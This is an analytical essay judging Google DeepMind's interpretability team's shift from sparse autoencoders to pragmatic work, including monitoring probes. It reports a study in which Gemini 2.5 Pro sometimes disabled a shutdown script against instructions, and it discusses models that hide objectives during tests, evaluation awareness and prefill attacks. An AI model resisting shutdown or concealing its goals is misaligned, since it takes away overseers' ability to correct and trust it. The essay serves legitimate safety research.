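The 2025 report announced the cut in its title, and the December post has the word "pivot" in its first sentence. Rob Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, said that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda under the December post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The public record contains most of the information needed to complete the short form for reporting a changed route.

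| Entry | What the team has made public |
|---|---|
| Old route | "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks" |
| Event | SAEs lost to linear probes on unfamiliar prompts, and other groups had similar results |
| New route | Three main routes, each with a user |
| Timing | "over the past year", with no date for the decision |
| Reason | AI models had changed, ambitious work had disappointed, and the new approach looked better |
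| Left open | How much of the team's time each route gets |
| For the reader | Don't expect near-complete understanding, or SAEs that transform the field |

The evidence on timing is the weakest. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's public posts, includes an advertisement for "Applied Interpretability Research" just before the negative results. The laboratory was therefore already hiring for practical work when it published those results, but an outsider can't tell whether it had seen them when it decided to hire.

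The December post also relies on memory. The team writes that it "would certainly have predicted" in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept. Hindsight bias would more likely have made the team remember having doubts. A recollection that makes the team's old forecast look worse is therefore more credible than one that makes it look better. The 2025 report contains a similar admission about harmful intent.

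The team's reasons have shifted a little. In the 2025 report, the team said it cut SAE research because the results were poor. In December it gave two causes, the change in AI models and the disappointing progress, but wrote that the strongest argument was now the promise of the new approach. In a footnote, it added that the "real reason" for its principles was the lessons of many projects, and that the Sonnet example wasn't decisive. Authors rarely separate the reason they present from the one they hold, and doing so counts in the team's favour, though nobody outside the group can check lessons from projects it doesn't describe.

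### Were the new routes on earlier lists?

Two of the three were on the list, near the top. Under the invented rates used for that list, finding the new route in the top three raises the chance of an honest revision from 50% to 79%. The match isn't exact, because "auditing for deception" might mean clearing a model of suspicion altogether, while the new route involves investigating one incident at a time. The 2022 ratings also date from Nanda's time at Anthropic, so they don't show what the Google DeepMind team thought.

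How the team spent its time is better evidence, and it spent most of 2024 on SAEs. Nanda said in his talk that the field had become "anchored on some narrow theories of change". It put too much of its effort into one theory, even though he had published 19 three years earlier.

The monitoring route, in its present form, came out of the failed experiment, in which linear probes outperformed SAEs. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes detected harmful intent, and wrote that companies could probably use them for cheap monitoring. Because the 2025 results suggested this route, they can't also confirm it, so the team needed new evidence that monitoring would work in practice.

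### Did the work change, or only its justification?

The work changed a lot. In one new project, researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. While solving maths problems in a command-line environment, the model learned that the environment would shut it down before it had finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

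The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Nobody examined the model's internals. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

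The team also used language models to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour. It didn't drop SAEs entirely. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the team's earlier collection of SAEs, was announced on 22 December 2025, three weeks after the pivot. The release fits the team's promise to keep SAEs as a tool, and finishing a nearly complete release can make sense even when starting one wouldn't.

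Using the invented rates, a substantial change in the work raises the chance of an honest revision from 50% to 86%. But a team can give up its methods and still protect itself. Six of the 2025 report's eight authors also signed the December post, which argues that the "skills, tools and tastes" of mechanistic interpretability researchers suit important and neglected problems. A reviewer should be wary of this convergence, because people who trained for one purpose now claim to be especially well placed for another.

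The team's own examples don't settle this. A pair of prompts was enough to make Sonnet 4.5 stop noticing tests, and careful reading explained the shutdown case. The team concedes that a scientific approach is "hardly unique to interpretability" and offers only its impression that the approach is more common there. One way to test this would be to give interpretability researchers and other machine learning researchers the same puzzles about model behaviour and the same amount of time, and have a third party judge their explanations.

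### What would now count as failure?

The team has clear stopping rules for individual projects, including the two-week limit on exploration, but not for the approach as a whole. It writes that this approach has "already shown itself to be more promising" than the old one, but doesn't name a result or a date that would lead it to say otherwise.

A few successful projects can't settle the question either, because the team allows researchers to choose a proxy task after seeing their findings. Some worthless explorations will look useful by chance, so a funder would need to know how many explorations the team dropped.

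The team's own standards suggest a condition. It wants applied work to reach "real users", or at least people who aren't interpretability researchers. A funder could therefore propose:

"By 1 December 2027, at least two groups outside the team will be using methods it developed to test or monitor released models, and each will have compared the method with the best simple alternative. Someone outside Google will check. If we fail, we will stop claiming that this approach does better than ambitious interpretability."

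### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

The team's first reason for the change was that AI had changed. This explains why some of the new work became possible. Researchers had predicted for years that models would notice when they were being tested but, according to the team, had hardly seen it happen before 2025. The change in AI doesn't explain the SAE results, because linear probes are older than SAEs and the team could have compared the two at the start of 2024. The team accepts this, saying that it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

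Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" in the field. He can point to a dated record, because he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research problems. Others also doubted the ambitious programme early. Charbel-Raphaël published his critique in 2023, and Tan (2024) announced a similar change of direction in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a year before the team did. The team thanks Rohin Shah, a colleague at Google DeepMind, for being right about many of these points "well before we were".

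In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed several faults of SAEs among the field's unsolved problems. Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote the paper, so the team knew about these faults well before it announced the larger pivot.

Still, leaving a subject off a list is a vague forecast, and many kinds of disappointing result would have seemed to confirm it. No one could have predicted from Hendrycks's omission that SAEs would lose at detecting a known concept but do well at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's record of which people and places it knows about. If the outcome was foreseeable, that reflects on the team's judgement in 2023 and 2024 more than on its honesty in 2025. A funder might reasonably trust the team's forecasts less, including those for the new approach.

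### A retreat from science?

Richard Ngo's general objection to theories of change applies here, but he also made a specific one. He distinguishes work that aims to influence politicians and company leaders, engineering that makes models somewhat safer, and science that seeks a fundamental understanding of intelligence. He thinks ambitious interpretability aimed at the science, while the pragmatic version aims at engineering and may in practice drift towards influencing politicians and company leaders. For example, a method that stops models from noticing tests could help fix a model, or it could only produce evidence to show officials.

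The companion post gives him some support, because the science-of-misalignment route depends partly on having "strong and rigorous evidence to present to stakeholders" when a model misbehaves. But such evidence might persuade a company to withdraw a dangerous model.

Shah, who also signed the 2025 report, replied that most progress in the world comes from partial improvements, and that Ngo should have made clear how much his criticism depended on thinking otherwise. Ngo then clarified that he didn't consider pragmatic interpretability a central example of work that had given up on solving the problem. The two disagree about what would make AI safe, and the tests for rationalization can't settle that disagreement.

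In the post, the team asks itself, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" It answers that it is, in a strictly technical sense, giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well.

### A retreat from verification?

Seth and Sankarapu's May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, places the pivot in a wider trend. They argue that laws increasingly require developers to provide evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but behavioural tests can't supply it, because a model that hides its objective during a test leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. Only evidence from inside the model could distinguish the two, and some of the largest laboratories stopped trying to produce that evidence in full just as governments began to ask for it.

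They link this to other changes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the United States replaced its own safety institute, and the international AI summits changed their theme from "Safety" to "Action" and then "Impact". They don't claim a common cause, and they name Anthropic as a counterexample. That caution is sensible because three unrelated changes, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way one time in four, and the authors chose which changes to include.

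They are right that the team gave up a kind of proof. The companion post recommends "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", so researchers would gather evidence about one suspicious act instead of trying to show that a model is safe. A footnote concedes that this doesn't help with a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone. But no laboratory had a working method for proving that a model is safe, so the team mostly gave up the hope of finding one.

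The two sides are also closer than the word "retreat" implies. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to use linear probes and to compare models before and after training, and both methods are on the team's list of things to work on.

### Is the practical standard a trap?

Other researchers now want similar standards for the whole field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. The paper scores work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, which is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A claim like "This could inform safety research" scores low on both. The paper cites Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of Claude as an example that scores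 high on both.

At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work "imperative" and don't ask all research to be useful immediately. One of them works at Google DeepMind, so their support isn't wholly independent of the company.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman argues that the field doesn't need a new standard. In decision theory, the value of an explanation is how much it improves a decision. In an invented case from the science of misalignment, a company catches a model planting a security hole and thinks there is a 20% chance that it was scheming. Withdrawing the model would mean a loss of 10 units, and keeping a scheming model would mean a loss of 100.

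| What the company knows before deciding | Expected cost | Value of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation, so it withdraws the model | 10 | – |
| Reading the model's reasoning, right 75% of the time | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| A study of its internals, right 80% of the time | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Studying the model's internals is worth 2.8 units on its own, but only 1.3 units more than reading the model's reasoning, which costs almost nothing. If the study costs more than 1.3 units, the company shouldn't commission it, even if the researchers would learn a lot from it.

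Yogesh objects to this way of judging in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it have to compete with methods that skip that work. The projects that survive are then those that improved some measure, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh thinks a group should commit either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

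The December post partly answers this. A proxy task can be a prediction about how a model will behave, so a project can pass by demonstrating understanding. But scoring a method's ability to discover the unexpected, where SAEs have done best, is much harder than scoring how well it detects harmful intent, which takes an afternoon. A field that relies on proxy tasks may undervalue discovery, although this team noticed that strength in SAEs and kept them for that reason.

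*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared four days after the team's post, defended the ambitious programme directly. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, also defended it in his reply, *In Defense of Curiosity*. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. That is enough people to pursue both approaches, unless funders all follow the same advice.

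### Has the new approach met its own standards?

Monitoring has made the most visible progress. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) appeared in January, weeks after the pivot. Its lead author, János Kramár, had also signed the 2025 report and the December post. *GateWatch* (2026), a paper from another group, describes researchers at Google and Anthropic as having explored deploying such probes to catch misuse in public-facing systems. This comes close to meeting the team's own test of whether anyone uses the work. The probe work also provides the fresh evidence that the monitoring route needed, because it concerns a new model and a practical setting.

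*GateWatch* builds its probes from SAE latents so that people can read the rule behind each decision. It reports that the best ordinary probe is more accurate but has no readable rule. This agrees with the 2025 finding that SAEs lose accuracy, but the readable rules give a reason to use them anyway.

However, misuse by today's users isn't the danger the team cares about most. The December post distinguishes applied work, such as monitoring for near-term misuse, from work aimed at AGI. The companion post calls applied work a "diversifying bet", which should do some good even if the team is wrong about much else. A probe that catches someone asking for help with a cyberattack might not catch a model that is hiding its own plans.

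The other routes have fewer results to support them. The best result for helping other safety work was Anthropic's. The shutdown study explained one model's behaviour in an artificial setting, and it predates the December post. Both routes assume that methods that work on current models will work on later, more capable ones. A commenter on the post doubted this for prefill attacks, in which researchers write the start of a model's answer to make it reveal a secret. These attacks may work now only because current models don't anticipate them. The commenter recommended training models to expect such attacks and then testing the methods on them. Nanda preferred to study real models where possible, because he doubted that findings from free exploration of artificial models would apply to others.

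### Answers to the three questions

The team's account of the change is probably truthful. The team reported the poor results while they were still embarrassing, changed its daily work, and moved mostly to routes that Nanda's group had rated highly in 2022. The strongest reason for doubt is that the new account still justifies keeping the team and still credits it with special skill. In the December post, the team also raises the question of whether it needs to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it doesn't. That denial is weak evidence on its own, but people outside the company, who had no such motive, had made the same arguments earlier.

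The new routes are partly sound. Each has an identified user, which the old route didn't. The evidence is strongest for monitoring, though mainly for monitoring human misuse. The science of misalignment is plausible, but the team hasn't yet shown a case where its investigation changed what a company did about a model. The claim that interpretability researchers are the right people for these problems is still untested.

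The work should go on, because each exploration takes few resources and the team stops those that fail. Researchers elsewhere should check their own options before copying the pivot, as the team itself warns. A funder outside Google with a similar proposal should ask for a failure condition covering the whole programme, and compare the applicants with people who have never worked on interpretability.

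The public record leaves out several facts that could change these answers:

- when the team decided to change direction, and who disagreed
- how it divides its time among the routes
- how many two-week explorations it has dropped since December 2025
- how often the Gemini probes catch real misuse, and how often they flag innocent users
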